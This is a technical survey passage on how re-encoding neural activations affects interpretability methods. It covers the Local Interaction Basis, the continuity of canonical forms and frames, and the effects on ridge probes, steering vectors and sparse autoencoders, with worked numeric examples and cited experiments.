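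Control engineers use the same construction to simplify models of physical systems. They compute one matrix that measures how strongly the inputs excite the internal states and another that measures how strongly those states affect the outputs, then choose coordinates in which the two matrices are diagonal and equal. They call the result a balanced realization and often discard the states with small diagonal entries. For activations, the balanced encoding minimizes tr(DSDᵀ) + tr(D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹), the same kind of expression that weight decay minimizes for two successive weight matrices.

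In the example with three inputs, the later quantity can be the next layer's output, with weights w = (1, 3). The gradient is w for every input, so G = wwᵀ has rank 1, and the only nonzero eigenvalue of SG is wᵀSw = 3 + 18 = 21. It equals the sum of the squared outputs, 16 + 4 + 1. After neuron 1 is doubled, S is diag(12, 2) and the weights are (1/2, 3), so the eigenvalue is still 3 + 18 = 21. The other direction has eigenvalue 0 because it doesn't affect the output.

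### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned this idea into an interpretability method. They start at the last layer they want to analyse, where they only center the activations and rotate them to their principal components. They then work backwards, and at each earlier layer they:

1. center the activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and whiten the rest;
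2. compute the gradient of every feature already found in the next layer with respect to the whitened activations, for every input;
3. add up the outer products of these gradients, average over the inputs, and rotate to the eigenvectors of the result;
4. drop directions with eigenvalues near zero and multiply each remaining direction by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The remaining directions are the layer's features. In the three-input example (leaving out the centering), the method drops the direction that doesn't matter and keeps one feature, which recovers the layer's output (4, −2 and 1) up to an overall sign. In general, if the eigenvalues are distinct, a hidden layer's features don't depend on its encoding except for their signs.

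Bushnaq and colleagues also hoped that the rotation would make interactions sparse, so that each feature affects only a few features in the next layer. For a single input, rotating both layers to the singular vectors of the gradient matrix pairs the features one to one. But the same rotation has to be used for all inputs, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved it gives the sparsest interactions. To test this, they estimated the strength of each interaction with integrated gradients and removed the weakest ones until performance fell below a threshold. They compared the results with those for principal components, which don't take later layers into account.

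#### Results on small networks

One test used five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Researchers already knew that such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. In the layer between attention and the next block, principal component analysis (PCA) produced 14 features across the five networks that appeared to have no effect on later layers, while the new basis produced 3. The new basis also needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the next block in only three.

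The individual features in the new basis weren't clearly easier to interpret than those in PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many of the leading features had over 90% of their variance at a single frequency. The totals were 74 for the new basis and 68 for PCA, but excluding one network changes them to 61 and 63.

The method did better on five small fully connected networks that classify CIFAR-10 images with about 47% accuracy. Its interactions were sparser than those of PCA at every layer of every network. In one network, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

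It also isolated one direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles, which PCA spread over several directions. In the final layer this direction alone separated the two groups almost as well as the whole network did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.932 compared with 0.946. (A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.)

The true label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. To test whether the rest was noise, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each input's value with the average for its true group, and the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles. But the replacement gives the network part of the correct answer, so some gain was to be expected.

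#### Results on language models

In GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model, the four leading features mostly tracked a word's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. PCA found much the same. Most of the other features examined had no clear interpretation. For example, one feature's strongest activations were mainly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain its moderate activations.

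In both bases, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in GPT2-small before the loss rose by 0.1, an increase they describe as relatively large. The new basis had a small, noisy advantage in GPT2-small and a more consistent one in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model for which they could use more data. They concluded that even the same improvement in GPT2-small wouldn't have made its interactions sparse enough to interpret, and that the method in its current form can't be applied to large language models.

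They also tried computing the gradients with respect to the final layer instead of the next one. On one of the modular addition networks, this required 131 and 82 interactions across the two main steps, compared with 133 and 82 for the original method. The choice of layer therefore doesn't seem to explain the failure.

Their own explanation is that a language model's features may outnumber the dimensions of its layers. If so, choosing a different rotation would not solve the problem, because every rotation of the whitened activations gives exactly d directions. They wanted to extend the method to bases with more directions than dimensions, and noted that the features of sparse autoencoders, which already allow this, seemed easier for people to interpret.

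## Where invariant descriptions become discontinuous

Canonical forms, frames and whitening can all make a description exactly invariant. A useful description should also be continuous, so that small changes in the activations cause only small changes in the description. Recorded activations always contain small errors. For example, bfloat16, a number format common in language models, rounds values near 1 by up to about 0.004. If an error of this size can substantially change a description, an analyst can't tell whether the description reflects the network or the rounding.

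In the running example, principal components (computed without centering) can change discontinuously. The activations u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) have second-moment matrix S = diag(2, 2), whose eigenvalues are equal, so there is no unique leading component. If neuron 1's activations are 0.1% larger, the leading component is the axis of neuron 1, which responds equally to both inputs. If neuron 1's activations are 0.1% smaller, the leading component is the axis of neuron 2, which responds in opposite ways to the two inputs. If only neuron 1's activation on the first input increases, to 1.001, the leading component lies 22.5 degrees from neuron 1's axis. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, tiny changes in the activations can turn the leading component to any direction. The eigenvectors that define the Local Interaction Basis have the same weakness.

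A yes-or-no verdict has to jump somewhere as the activations move gradually from a clear yes to a clear no. Jumps caused by the method of removing the encoding are the ones to worry about, since they occur even when the original description q is continuous.

### Canonical forms for permutations and rotations

Dym and colleagues prove that a canonical form preserves the continuity of every continuous description exactly when the canonical form is a continuous function of the activations. Sorting the neurons' values on a single input is continuous, because two values are equal when they cross and so the sorted list doesn't jump.

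The integers acting on the line by addition are a simple example of a group with no continuous canonical form. Rescaling a positive activation by powers of 2 is the same action after taking base-2 logarithms. A canonical form c must satisfy c(x + 1) = c(x), and c(x) − x must be an integer because c(x) lies in the orbit of x. If c were continuous, c(x) − x would be a constant k, since a continuous integer-valued function on the line is constant. But then c(x + 1) would be x + 1 + k, which is not c(x), so c cannot be continuous. The same discontinuity appears in floating-point arithmetic, where a computer stores a positive number as a power of 2 times a factor between 1 and 2. The factor drops from almost 2 to 1 as the number increases to a power of 2.

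Dym and colleagues prove the same result with loops, which lets them extend it to other groups. The orbits of the integers form a circle, since moving from x to x + 1 returns to the same orbit. A continuous canonical form would map one trip around this circle to a closed loop on the line. Every loop on the line can shrink to a point. Mapping the shrinking loop back to orbits would then shrink a full trip around the circle to a point, which is impossible. For rotations of the plane, the proof uses spheres instead of loops.

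The table gives their results for a layer with d neurons and n inputs. SO(d) is the group of rotations without reflections.

| Group | A continuous canonical form exists | None exists |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations of d ≥ 2 neurons | n = 1 | n ≥ 2 |
| O(d) | n ≤ d | n > d |
| SO(d), d ≥ 2 | n < d | n ≥ d |

When a layer has at least as many neurons as inputs, the continuous canonical form for O(d) is the matrix (HᵀH)^(1/2), with rows of zeros added for the remaining neurons. Rotations don't change HᵀH because it contains the inner products between inputs. In the running example, HᵀH = 2I, so the canonical activations are (√2, 0) and (0, √2). An experiment with 500 prompts and 4,096 neurons could use this form, with one coordinate for each prompt.

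Three-dimensional frames that fix one axis at a time have a related problem. *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* (2026) points out that once the first axis follows a given direction, no rule for choosing a perpendicular second axis can be continuous over all directions. This follows from the hairy ball theorem, which says that a continuous field of tangent vectors on a sphere must be zero somewhere.

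For permutations, a discontinuity can arise with just two neurons and two inputs. Let neuron 1's activations on the two inputs be (cos θ, sin θ), and let neuron 2's be (−cos θ, −sin θ). As θ goes from 0 to π, the neurons exchange activations without ever having the same ones. Their activations stay a fixed distance apart, so a continuous canonical form can't switch which neuron it lists first. If it lists neuron 1 first at the start, it must also do so at the end. But the final activations are the original ones with the neurons swapped, so a canonical form must now list neuron 2 first. This can't happen with a single input, because two points on a line can't change places without meeting.

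Averaging over a few orderings doesn't remove the discontinuity. Dym and colleagues prove that with at least two neurons and two inputs, the only frame that preserves continuity is the full set of d! permutations. Away from ties, such a frame can't change gradually, since a permutation is either in the set or not. Any activations with distinct neurons can move continuously to any others without a tie, so the frame must be the same for all of them. By the frame condition, it must then contain every permutation. For SO(2) and at least two inputs, they prove that no frame with a bounded number of rotations preserves continuity.

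### Weighted frames that preserve continuity

Unequal weights can remove the jumps if the weight of each ordering falls to zero before that ordering changes. Dym and colleagues build such a weighted frame from a fixed list of directions in the n-dimensional space of inputs. For each direction, they compute a weighted sum of each neuron's activations and sort the neurons by these sums. The ordering's weight is proportional to the smallest gap between any two sums, so both the gap and the weight shrink to zero as two neurons get close to changing places.

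This works if every set of distinct neurons has at least one direction in which no two sums are equal. For d neurons and n inputs, almost any (d − 1)n directions are enough, so 20 neurons and 10 inputs need 190 orderings instead of 20!. In this notation, the paper's theorem gives d(n − 1), while its summary of results gives the correct number, (d − 1)n. For three neurons and two inputs, the theorem's formula gives three directions, but three are not enough because a triangle can have one side perpendicular to each of them, which creates a tie in every direction.

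The fixed list fails if two neurons have identical activations, since every gap between them is then zero. A second construction handles this case by drawing a direction at random and weighting each ordering by the probability that the direction produces it. Many more orderings can have positive weight than with the fixed list, but an analyst can sample directions instead of listing the orderings.

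For rotations of the plane, the weighted frame has one term per input. Each term rotates the activations until that input's activation lies along the first axis. This rotation is undefined if the activation is zero, so the term's weight goes to zero as the activation shrinks relative to the longest one. In d dimensions with n inputs, a similar frame for O(d) can need 2n(n − 1)···(n − d + 2) terms, which is about 120 billion for 10 neurons and 20 inputs. For wide layers, sampling from the Haar distribution is more practical.

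*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) uses a maximum instead of an average. To decide whether an image contains a horse, the method tries different rotations of the image and keeps the one with the highest horse score. The chosen rotation can jump when two rotations tie, but the maximum score is continuous because both rotations have the same score at that point.

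The guarantee requires the maximum to exist, as it does over a compact set of transformations. Over GL(d), the maximum may not exist, and the guarantee can fail. One example is the least upper bound of the cosine similarity between two activations over all re-encodings. If the activations are linearly independent, re-encoding can bring the cosine arbitrarily close to 1 but never to 1 itself, so the bound is 1. If one activation is a negative multiple of the other, the cosine is −1 in every encoding. The bound therefore jumps from −1 to 1 when the second activation moves by any amount off the line through the first.

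### How much discontinuity costs in practice

Dym and colleagues tested their weighted frames on MNIST digits. They turned each digit into 100 points in the plane, shuffled the points, and trained a small fully connected network to recognize the digit. For the canonical form, they sorted the points along the horizontal axis. For the averages, they used one random ordering per training step and 1 to 25 orderings per digit at test time.

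| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Orderings per digit at test time |
|---|---|---|
| No invariance | 25.5 | – |
| Sorting along one axis | 85.6 | 1 |
| Weighted frame, fixed directions | 75.5 / 85.6 / 87.1 / 88.4 | 1 / 5 / 10 / 25 |
| Weighted frame, random directions | 74.2 / 85.9 / 87.6 / 88.7 | 1 / 5 / 10 / 25 |
| Sampling from all permutations | 21.0 / 22.4 / 22.6 / 22.6 | 1 / 5 / 10 / 25 |

Most of the gain comes from having a consistent order. Sorting raises accuracy by 60 percentage points, and the best weighted frame adds another 3. With a single ordering, the weighted frames do about 10 points worse than sorting, and they need about five orderings to match it. Some of their final advantage may come from combining 25 predictions, which often helps a classifier, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of continuity. Sampling from all permutations does badly, even though the exact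 average would be continuous, because 25 samples cover only a tiny fraction of the 100! orderings.

They also looked for jumps in equiadapt, a public software library that learns a canonical rotation for three-dimensional shapes. They started from a shape whose points all lie on one line, so that many rotations leave it unchanged, and compared pairs of slightly perturbed copies. The learned rotations differed by 111% of their own size on average, compared with 0.002% near an ordinary shape. The downstream classifier's outputs differed by 4.1%, compared with 0.09%. The classifier had evidently learned to tolerate most of the jump, but a description that reads off individual coordinates would not have that tolerance.

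In *When and How to Canonize*, Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) examine whether discontinuity makes learning harder. They bound the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data. The bound depends on how many small balls are needed to cover all possible inputs. A canonical form reduces this number most when it preserves the distances between orbits, as sorting a list of numbers does. A discontinuous form can send nearby orbits to distant points, and in the worst case it doesn't reduce this number at all.

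For clouds of 100 points in a three-dimensional unit cube and balls of radius 1/4, their formulas show that covering the orbits takes at most about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ balls. Sorting the points by their first coordinate, with later coordinates to break ties, raises the number to at least 2²⁰¹, or about 3 × 10⁶⁰. If the points are instead sorted in the order in which a Hilbert curve, a path that winds through the whole cube, visits them, the number of balls grows only polynomially with the number of points. Dym and colleagues' theorem implies that this method must also be discontinuous somewhere, so the severity of the jumps matters as well as their existence. *Generative Modeling with Orbit-Space Particle Flow Matching* (2026) draws a similar distinction and analyses canonical forms that give nearby orbits nearby representatives.

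Sverdlov and colleagues acknowledge that these are upper bounds and may not be tight. Canonical forms can also have an advantage that continuity doesn't capture. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Canonicalization*, give the example of learning the smallest entry of a list. A linear function can pick out this entry after sorting, because it comes first, but averaging a linear function over all permutations can produce only a multiple of the sum. For finite groups, their bounds favour averaging when data are scarce and canonical forms when data are plentiful, provided the target is simple to express in the canonical form.

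### One neuron and two inputs under GL(1)

Dym and colleagues' main theorems concern compact groups. The corresponding results for GL(d) below are derivations from the definitions, not theorems from their paper.

Start with one neuron and two inputs. The activation matrix is a pair H = (x, y), which we assume is not (0, 0), and GL(1) multiplies it by any nonzero number. The orbit of H is therefore the line through H and the origin, without the origin. A canonical form picks one nonzero point on each line. If it is continuous, then for H = (cos θ, sin θ) it has the form

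c(θ) = r(θ)(cos θ, sin θ),

where r is continuous and never zero, so r keeps the same sign throughout. When θ reaches π, the line is the same as at the start, so c(π) = c(0). But (cos π, sin π) = −(cos 0, sin 0), so r(π) = −r(0), which has the opposite sign. This contradiction rules out a continuous canonical form.

The lines and their points together form a Möbius band, a strip with a half twist. A continuous choice of a nonzero point on every line would trace a path once around the band that never touches the centre line and ends where it began. This is impossible because the half twist brings any path that avoids the centre line back on the other side after one circuit. The band is therefore a nontrivial bundle, and no continuous canonical form exists, since one would trivialize it.

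In the running example, neuron 2 has activations (1, −1) on the two inputs. Suppose an analyst removes the neuron's scale and sign by dividing by the activation with the largest absolute value. Then (1, −0.99) stays the same, but (0.99, −1) becomes (−0.99, 1). A change of 0.01 in each activation has reversed which input appears to activate the neuron more. ReLU neurons avoid this problem because their weights can absorb only positive scalings, so dividing (x, y) by its length gives a continuous canonical form for any neuron that isn't dead.

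The same argument works for d neurons and more than d inputs, with H of rank d. Let neuron 1 have activations (cos θ, sin θ) on the first two inputs and zero on the rest, and let each other neuron respond with activation 1 to its own input from the remaining ones. A canonical form multiplies this matrix by some invertible A(θ). If the canonical form is continuous, so is A(θ), and its determinant can't change sign because it is never zero. Between θ = 0 and θ = π, only the sign of neuron 1 changes, so the two encodings are equivalent and must have the same canonical form. This requires det A(π) = −det A(0), which is again a contradiction. (With exactly d inputs, the identity matrix is a continuous canonical form, but every invariant description is then constant.)

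Averaging over the rotations left by whitening restores continuity. Whitening one neuron divides (x, y) by its length, which leaves (cos θ, sin θ) or its negative. The averaged description is

q̄ = ½[q(cos θ, sin θ) + q(−cos θ, −sin θ)],

and it has the same value at θ = 0 and θ = π. If q is the activation on the first input, the average is 0. If q is the square of that activation, the average is cos²θ, or x²/(x² + y²), the first input's share of the neuron's total squared activation. For d neurons, S^(−1/2) varies continuously as long as H has rank d, and the average over O(d) preserves continuity because the group is compact. So for activations of full rank, every continuous description has an average that is both invariant under GL(d) and continuous.

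### Activations with missing directions

The restriction to full rank is essential. Suppose a description q is invariant under GL(d) and continuous on all activation matrices, including those of lower rank. Multiplying the activations by a positive number t is a transformation in GL(d), so q(tH) = q(H). As t shrinks to 0, tH approaches the zero matrix, so continuity gives q(H) = q(0) for every H, which means that all activation matrices have the same description.

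The conclusion is the same if we exclude the zero matrix, which no working layer produces, and allow only matrices of rank d or d − 1, with at least d inputs. Let H have rank d, and let V be any (d − 1)-dimensional subspace of its row space. We can re-encode the layer so that the first d − 1 neurons span V, then shrink the last neuron's activations towards zero. The description stays the same throughout, so by continuity it has the same value in the limit, where the row space is V. Every (d − 1)-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional row space therefore has the same description as that row space. Two such subspaces that share d − 2 dimensions lie in a common d-dimensional row space, so their descriptions agree. We can get from any (d − 1)-dimensional subspace to any other by changing one dimension at a time, so the description is constant.

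Whitening amplifies noise near a missing direction. Suppose neuron 1 has activation 1 on all four inputs, and neuron 2 contains only noise. The noise is 0.001 times (1, 1, −1, −1) in one recording and 0.001 times (1, −1, 1, −1) in another. In both recordings, the four activation vectors are almost identical, with pairwise cosines of at least 0.999998. Whitening multiplies neuron 1 by 1/2 and neuron 2 by 500, which makes the two neurons equally strong.

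| | Raw cosine | Whitened cosine, first recording | Whitened cosine, second recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1 and 2 | ≈ 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inputs 1 and 3 | ≈ 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inputs 1 and 4 | ≈ 1 | 0 | 0 |

The whitened cosines depend entirely on the pattern of the noise, and reducing its variance to 10⁻¹² would not change them. If the noise were exactly zero, an analyst could whiten neuron 1 alone, and all the cosines would be 1. In a trained layer, rounding errors can have the same effect as this noise. If one neuron's activations are an exact combination of the others', the activations have no variance in one direction, and rounding errors will usually add some.

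### Including the next layer's weights

A description may also use the next layer's weights W. This allows continuous invariants that aren't constant, such as the product WH that the next layer receives. Any q(H, W) that is continuous on all pairs and invariant under GL(d) depends only on WH.

The proof rescales the directions that have no effect on the product.

1. W ignores an activation direction if it sends that direction to zero. Split the activation space into the ignored directions and a complementary subspace, and let D multiply the ignored directions by t while leaving the complement alone. Then WD⁻¹ = W. As t shrinks to 0, DH loses its components along the ignored directions. By continuity, q has the same value after we delete these components.
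2. The remaining activations span some subspace R. Choose a complement to R, which contains directions that H never uses, and let D multiply it by s while leaving R alone. Then DH = H. As s grows, WD⁻¹ tends to a matrix that agrees with W on R and sends the complement to zero. Again q has the same value in the limit.
3. Neither step changes WH. Afterwards, W sends different vectors in R to different outputs and sends the complement to zero. Suppose two pairs that have gone through both steps have the same product. We can map each vector in the first pair's R to the vector in the second pair's R with the same output, and map one complement to the other. This gives an invertible re-encoding that carries the first pair to the second, so q has the same value on both.

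In the running example, W = (1, 3) maps the direction (3, −1) to zero. Removing the components of u and v along this direction leaves (0.4, 1.2) and (−0.2, −0.6). The outputs are still 4 and −2, but the two activations, which were perpendicular, now point in opposite directions. A continuous invariant description can't distinguish the original pair from the new one.

The distance between attention keys that Yao and colleagues propose satisfies this condition, because it depends only on products of queries and keys. The eigenvalues of SG, which measure how much a layer's variation affects a later quantity, also satisfy it when that quantity is the next layer's output. In that case G = WᵀW, and the nonzero eigenvalues of SG are those of (WH)(WH)ᵀ.

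The result severely restricts other descriptions. A description that is continuous for all activations and weights, and invariant under all of GL(d), can describe only the next layer's input. It therefore can't capture a difference between activations that the weights W map to zero, even if another part of the network uses that difference. An analyst can expand W to include every matrix that acts on the layer, but the same theorem then applies to the larger W.

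### Restricting the activations or relaxing invariance

Continuity arguably matters only on the activation matrices that occur in practice. Whitening followed by an average over rotations is continuous on these if they are well conditioned. Let σ be the smallest singular value of H, and let δ be the largest factor by which the matrix of errors stretches a vector. If δ is less than σ, every whitened inner product changes by at most δ/σ. For the earlier dataset of u, v and (1, 0), σ is √2, so errors with δ = 0.01 change the inner products by at most about 0.007. In the noise example, σ is 0.002, and the same errors could change the inner products completely.

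Whether H is well conditioned depends on the encoding. Whitening gives any full-rank H a condition number of 1, and other re-encodings can make the condition number arbitrarily large. To state an invariant requirement instead, an analyst has to know how large the errors are in each direction. If N is the second-moment matrix of the errors, re-encoding by D changes N to DNDᵀ but leaves the eigenvalues of N⁻¹S the same. The analyst can require all of these eigenvalues, which are signal-to-noise ratios, to be large.

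Restricting the conditioning doesn't make a continuous canonical form possible. In the Möbius argument, the neurons' activations are perpendicular and have length 1 for every θ, so S is the identity and the conditioning is perfect throughout. To get a continuous canonical form, an analyst has to exclude enough activations to break the loop. With one neuron, it is enough to exclude those with zero activation on the first input, because (1, y/x) is then a continuous canonical form. However, this form is extremely sensitive to small changes near the excluded activations. For example, it sends (0.01, 1) to (1, 100) and (−0.01, 1) to (1, −100).

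*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) takes this approach with permutations of a network's neurons, and shows that continuous canonical forms exist once certain sets of weights are excluded. For instance, sorting neurons by their biases is continuous as long as no two biases are equal. The excluded sets can be so small that random weights almost never fall in them, but we can't infer from this how often weights come close.

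Experiments with molecules show why closeness matters. In *LexiCan*, Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026) orient each molecule by a series of sorting rules, starting with the atom farthest from the centre. They prove that, for almost every arrangement of atoms, the resulting canonical form changes in proportion to a small enough perturbation. They then perturb molecules from a dataset of symmetric structures and count how often the canonical form moves by more than 0.1.

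| Size of perturbation | Jumps with principal components | Jumps with LexiCan |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 17.1% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 51.5% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| 10⁻² | 54.3% | 52.2% |

LexiCan is clearly better for tiny perturbations, but its advantage is nearly gone for perturbations of 0.01. This is probably partly because it treats lengths and angles as tied if they differ by less than about 0.001, which hides only the smallest perturbations. Symmetric molecules are also a hard test, since symmetry creates exact ties.

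Principal components may also be unstable in wide layers. Suppose 768 eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.015 and 36.6, the range that Cain measured in a much smaller layer. Neighbouring eigenvalues then differ by about 1%. With 10,000 Gaussian samples, the standard error of a variance is about 1.4%, larger than that gap. The order of the principal components, and many of their directions, would therefore change from one sample of inputs to the next, even though exact ties would almost never occur. An analyst can still describe the subspace spanned by a group of components if a wide gap separates that group's eigenvalues from the rest.

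The other option is to accept approximate invariance, for instance by adding a small multiple of the identity to S before whitening. In the noise example, adding 0.01 times the identity changes the cosine between inputs 1 and 4 from 0 to 0.999, but the cosine returns to 0 in an equivalent encoding that makes neuron 2's activations 1,000 times larger. The result for missing directions implies that every formula that uses H alone must be discontinuous somewhere, depend on the encoding or be constant.

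Adding a multiple of the error matrix N avoids this choice by using information that H doesn't contain. If both neurons' errors have variance 0.000001, adding 100N gives inputs 1 and 4 a cosine of 0.98 in every encoding. As long as N has full rank, the averaged description is continuous even when H has missing directions. The analyst has to measure N, perhaps by running the network at two numerical precisions, and justify the factor of 100, since a factor of 1 would give a cosine of 0.33.

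## What invariance does for probes, steering vectors, sparse dictionaries and neuron labels

An interpretability method usually has several steps, and a re-encoding may affect only one of them. An analyst can often replace that step and keep the rest, which is simpler than averaging the whole method over encodings.

### Linear probes

Suppose an analyst fits a probe w by least squares to target values y, using activations that span all d dimensions. Re-encoding the activations by D changes the fitted weights to D⁻ᵀw and leaves every prediction the same. Averaging changes nothing here, because converting the refitted probes back to the original coordinates gives w every time.

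Most analysts add a ridge penalty, λ|w|², to discourage large weights, and this penalty depends on the encoding. Take a single neuron with activations h₁, …, h_n, and let s be the sum of their squares. Minimizing Σ(y_i − wh_i)² + λw² gives w = Σh_iy_i/(s + λ). If we multiply the activations by t and refit, an input with original activation h gets the prediction

(th) · tΣh_iy_i/(t²s + λ) = c(t) · hΣh_iy_i/s, where c(t) = t²s/(t²s + λ).

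The penalty therefore multiplies the unregularized prediction by c(t). With s = λ = 1, c(t) is 0.5 at t = 1, 0.99 at t = 10 and 0.01 at t = 0.1. As with cosines, the average over a growing window of scales depends on an arbitrary choice of window. As T grows, it tends to 1/2 if log t runs from −T to T, and to 2/3 if log t runs from −T to 2T.

With one neuron, an analyst can undo the change by retuning λ to t²λ, but with two neurons this can fail. In the running example, the next layer's weights (1, 3) give outputs of 4 and −2 for u and v. A ridge probe fitted to those outputs with λ = 2 has weights (0.5, 1.5). After doubling neuron 1, refitting gives (0.4, 1.5), which is equivalent to (0.8, 1.5) in the original coordinates. For an input with original activation (3, −1.1), the probe's output changes from −0.15 to 0.75, so a probe that classifies by sign assigns the input to the other class.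 No single λ restores the old probe, because restoring neuron 1's weight requires λ = 8 and restoring neuron 2's requires λ = 2. Yao and colleagues note that the ridge penalty leaves a probe equivariant only under maps that preserve distances.

Dropping the penalty isn't always possible. With 500 labelled prompts and 4,096 neurons, infinitely many probes typically fit the labels exactly. Software often returns the one with the smallest |w|, so the result again depends on the encoding.

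A better remedy is to replace |w|² with wᵀTw, where T is a matrix that becomes DTDᵀ after re-encoding. Choosing T = S, the second-moment matrix of the activations, amounts to whitening before ridge regression. But this penalty divides every prediction on the fitted data by 1 + λ, so it doesn't favour strong directions over weak ones. Choosing T = N, the second-moment matrix of the activation errors, is more useful. The penalty wᵀNw is the expected squared error that those errors add to the probe's output. If N has full rank, this penalty selects a single probe even when there are fewer prompts than neurons.

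### Steering vectors

A steering vector δ is a displacement that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. They often compute it as the mean activation on texts that show a behaviour minus the mean on texts that don't. Re-encoding changes δ to Dδ, and adding Dδ to the re-encoded activations has the same effect as before, because WD⁻¹(Dh + Dδ) = W(h + δ).

Normalizing δ to length 1 breaks this. Suppose δ = (1, 1) and the next layer's weights are (1, 3). Adding δ raises the next layer's output by 4 in every encoding. Adding the normalized vector raises it by 4/√2, or 2.83, in the original encoding, but by 4/√5, or 1.79, after doubling neuron 1. In the original coordinates, the normalized vector is δ/|Dδ|, which always points in the direction of δ. Any average over encodings therefore preserves the direction, but its strength depends on the chosen distribution over encodings.

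An analyst can instead measure strength by |Wδ|, the size of the change in the next layer's input, which is 4 in both encodings. This measure depends only on the product WH, so it also avoids the discontinuities of whitening. Yao and colleagues show that published conventions differ. One steering method normalizes its vectors across behaviours but not across layers, and another doesn't normalize them at all, so the same coefficient can produce different displacements.

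Researchers also ablate directions, which means subtracting each activation's component along δ. In the original encoding, v = (1, −1) is perpendicular to δ, so ablation doesn't change it and the output stays at −2. After doubling neuron 1, v becomes (2, −1) and δ becomes (2, 1). Ablation then turns v into (0.8, −1.6) and changes the output from −2 to −4.4. The same experiment would suggest that the direction is irrelevant to this input in one encoding and important in the other.

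To make ablation equivariant, one can use a probe w to measure how much of δ is present:

h → h − δ(wᵀh)/(wᵀδ).

This works for any probe that transforms correctly. The choice w = S⁻¹δ gives the ordinary perpendicular projection in whitened coordinates.

Probes and steering vectors transform differently, although both are lists of d numbers and analysts therefore sometimes compare them by cosine similarity or steer with probe weights. Yao and colleagues prove that if d is at least 2, no equivariant rule converts every probe into a nonzero steering vector. In two dimensions, take the probe (1, 0), which reads neuron 1. Every invertible matrix with rows (1, 0) and (a, b) leaves this probe unchanged, so under an equivariant rule it must also leave the resulting steering vector (x, y) unchanged. That requires ax + by = y for every a and every nonzero b, which is possible only if x = y = 0.

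Converting a probe w into a steering vector requires extra information, which can come from the data's second-moment matrix S = Σh_ih_iᵀ, because Sw transforms like a displacement. For a least-squares probe without a penalty, Sw equals Σy_ih_i. If half of the n labels are 1 and half are −1, this sum is n/2 times the difference of the class means, so Sw is exactly the usual steering vector, up to length.

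### Sparse autoencoders

In principle, a sparse autoencoder can adapt to a re-encoding D of the activations. Multiplying the decoder's directions by D and compensating with D⁻¹ in the encoder leaves every feature activation unchanged. Yao and colleagues observe that the training loss prevents this because it measures reconstruction error by Euclidean distance, which only rotations preserve.

For example, suppose a dictionary contains the axes of two neurons and allows one active feature at a time. The best reconstruction of the activation (2, 3) uses feature 2, which leaves an error of 2, while feature 1 would leave an error of 3. Doubling neuron 1 changes the activation to (4, 3), and the best reconstruction then uses feature 1.

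The sparsity penalty is another reason that training on re-encoded activations can produce a different dictionary. Many autoencoders keep each decoder direction d_j at length 1 and penalize the sum of the feature activations. After a re-encoding D, rescaling Dd_j to length 1 multiplies that feature's activation by |Dd_j|, so features along stretched directions are penalized more.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested how whitening changes the result. They trained autoencoders on middle layers of two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening, for 20 combinations of model, dictionary size, architecture and sparsity. The ReLU versions penalize the feature activations, and the Top-K versions keep only the K largest. Three of the benchmark scores were:

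| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy of probes that use one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Selective effect of removing features | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The gain in probe accuracy is consistent across both architectures. The 372% improvement that Sarawatula and Klindt report for ReLU makes the last row look more impressive than it is. The starting value was close to zero, and even the whitened ReLU version scored below the plain Top-K one. The change in the Top-K version was not statistically significant.

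Their method isn't invariant to GL(d), and they didn't design it to be. It computes the sparsity penalty in whitened coordinates but converts the reconstruction back to the original coordinates before measuring its error, so the error still depends on them. If it measured the error in whitened coordinates too, changing the original coordinates would only rotate the whitened ones, which doesn't affect the loss. They suggest that whitening may already cause the method to use part of the dictionary for noisy directions, and this change would probably make that worse.

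### Unstable features and reproducible subspaces

Even with a fixed encoding, two training runs can find different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with one of that run's decoder directions. These cosines don't depend on the encoding, because the weights around the residual stream can absorb only rotations and an overall scale.

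On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, made up 45% of the total in one set of figures for this setting and 52% in another. Unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%, made up 8% and 10%. More training didn't remove the instability, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features had less effect than the stable ones. Removing them changed the reconstruction and the next-word predictions only slightly, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones to compensate for their being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatically generated labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

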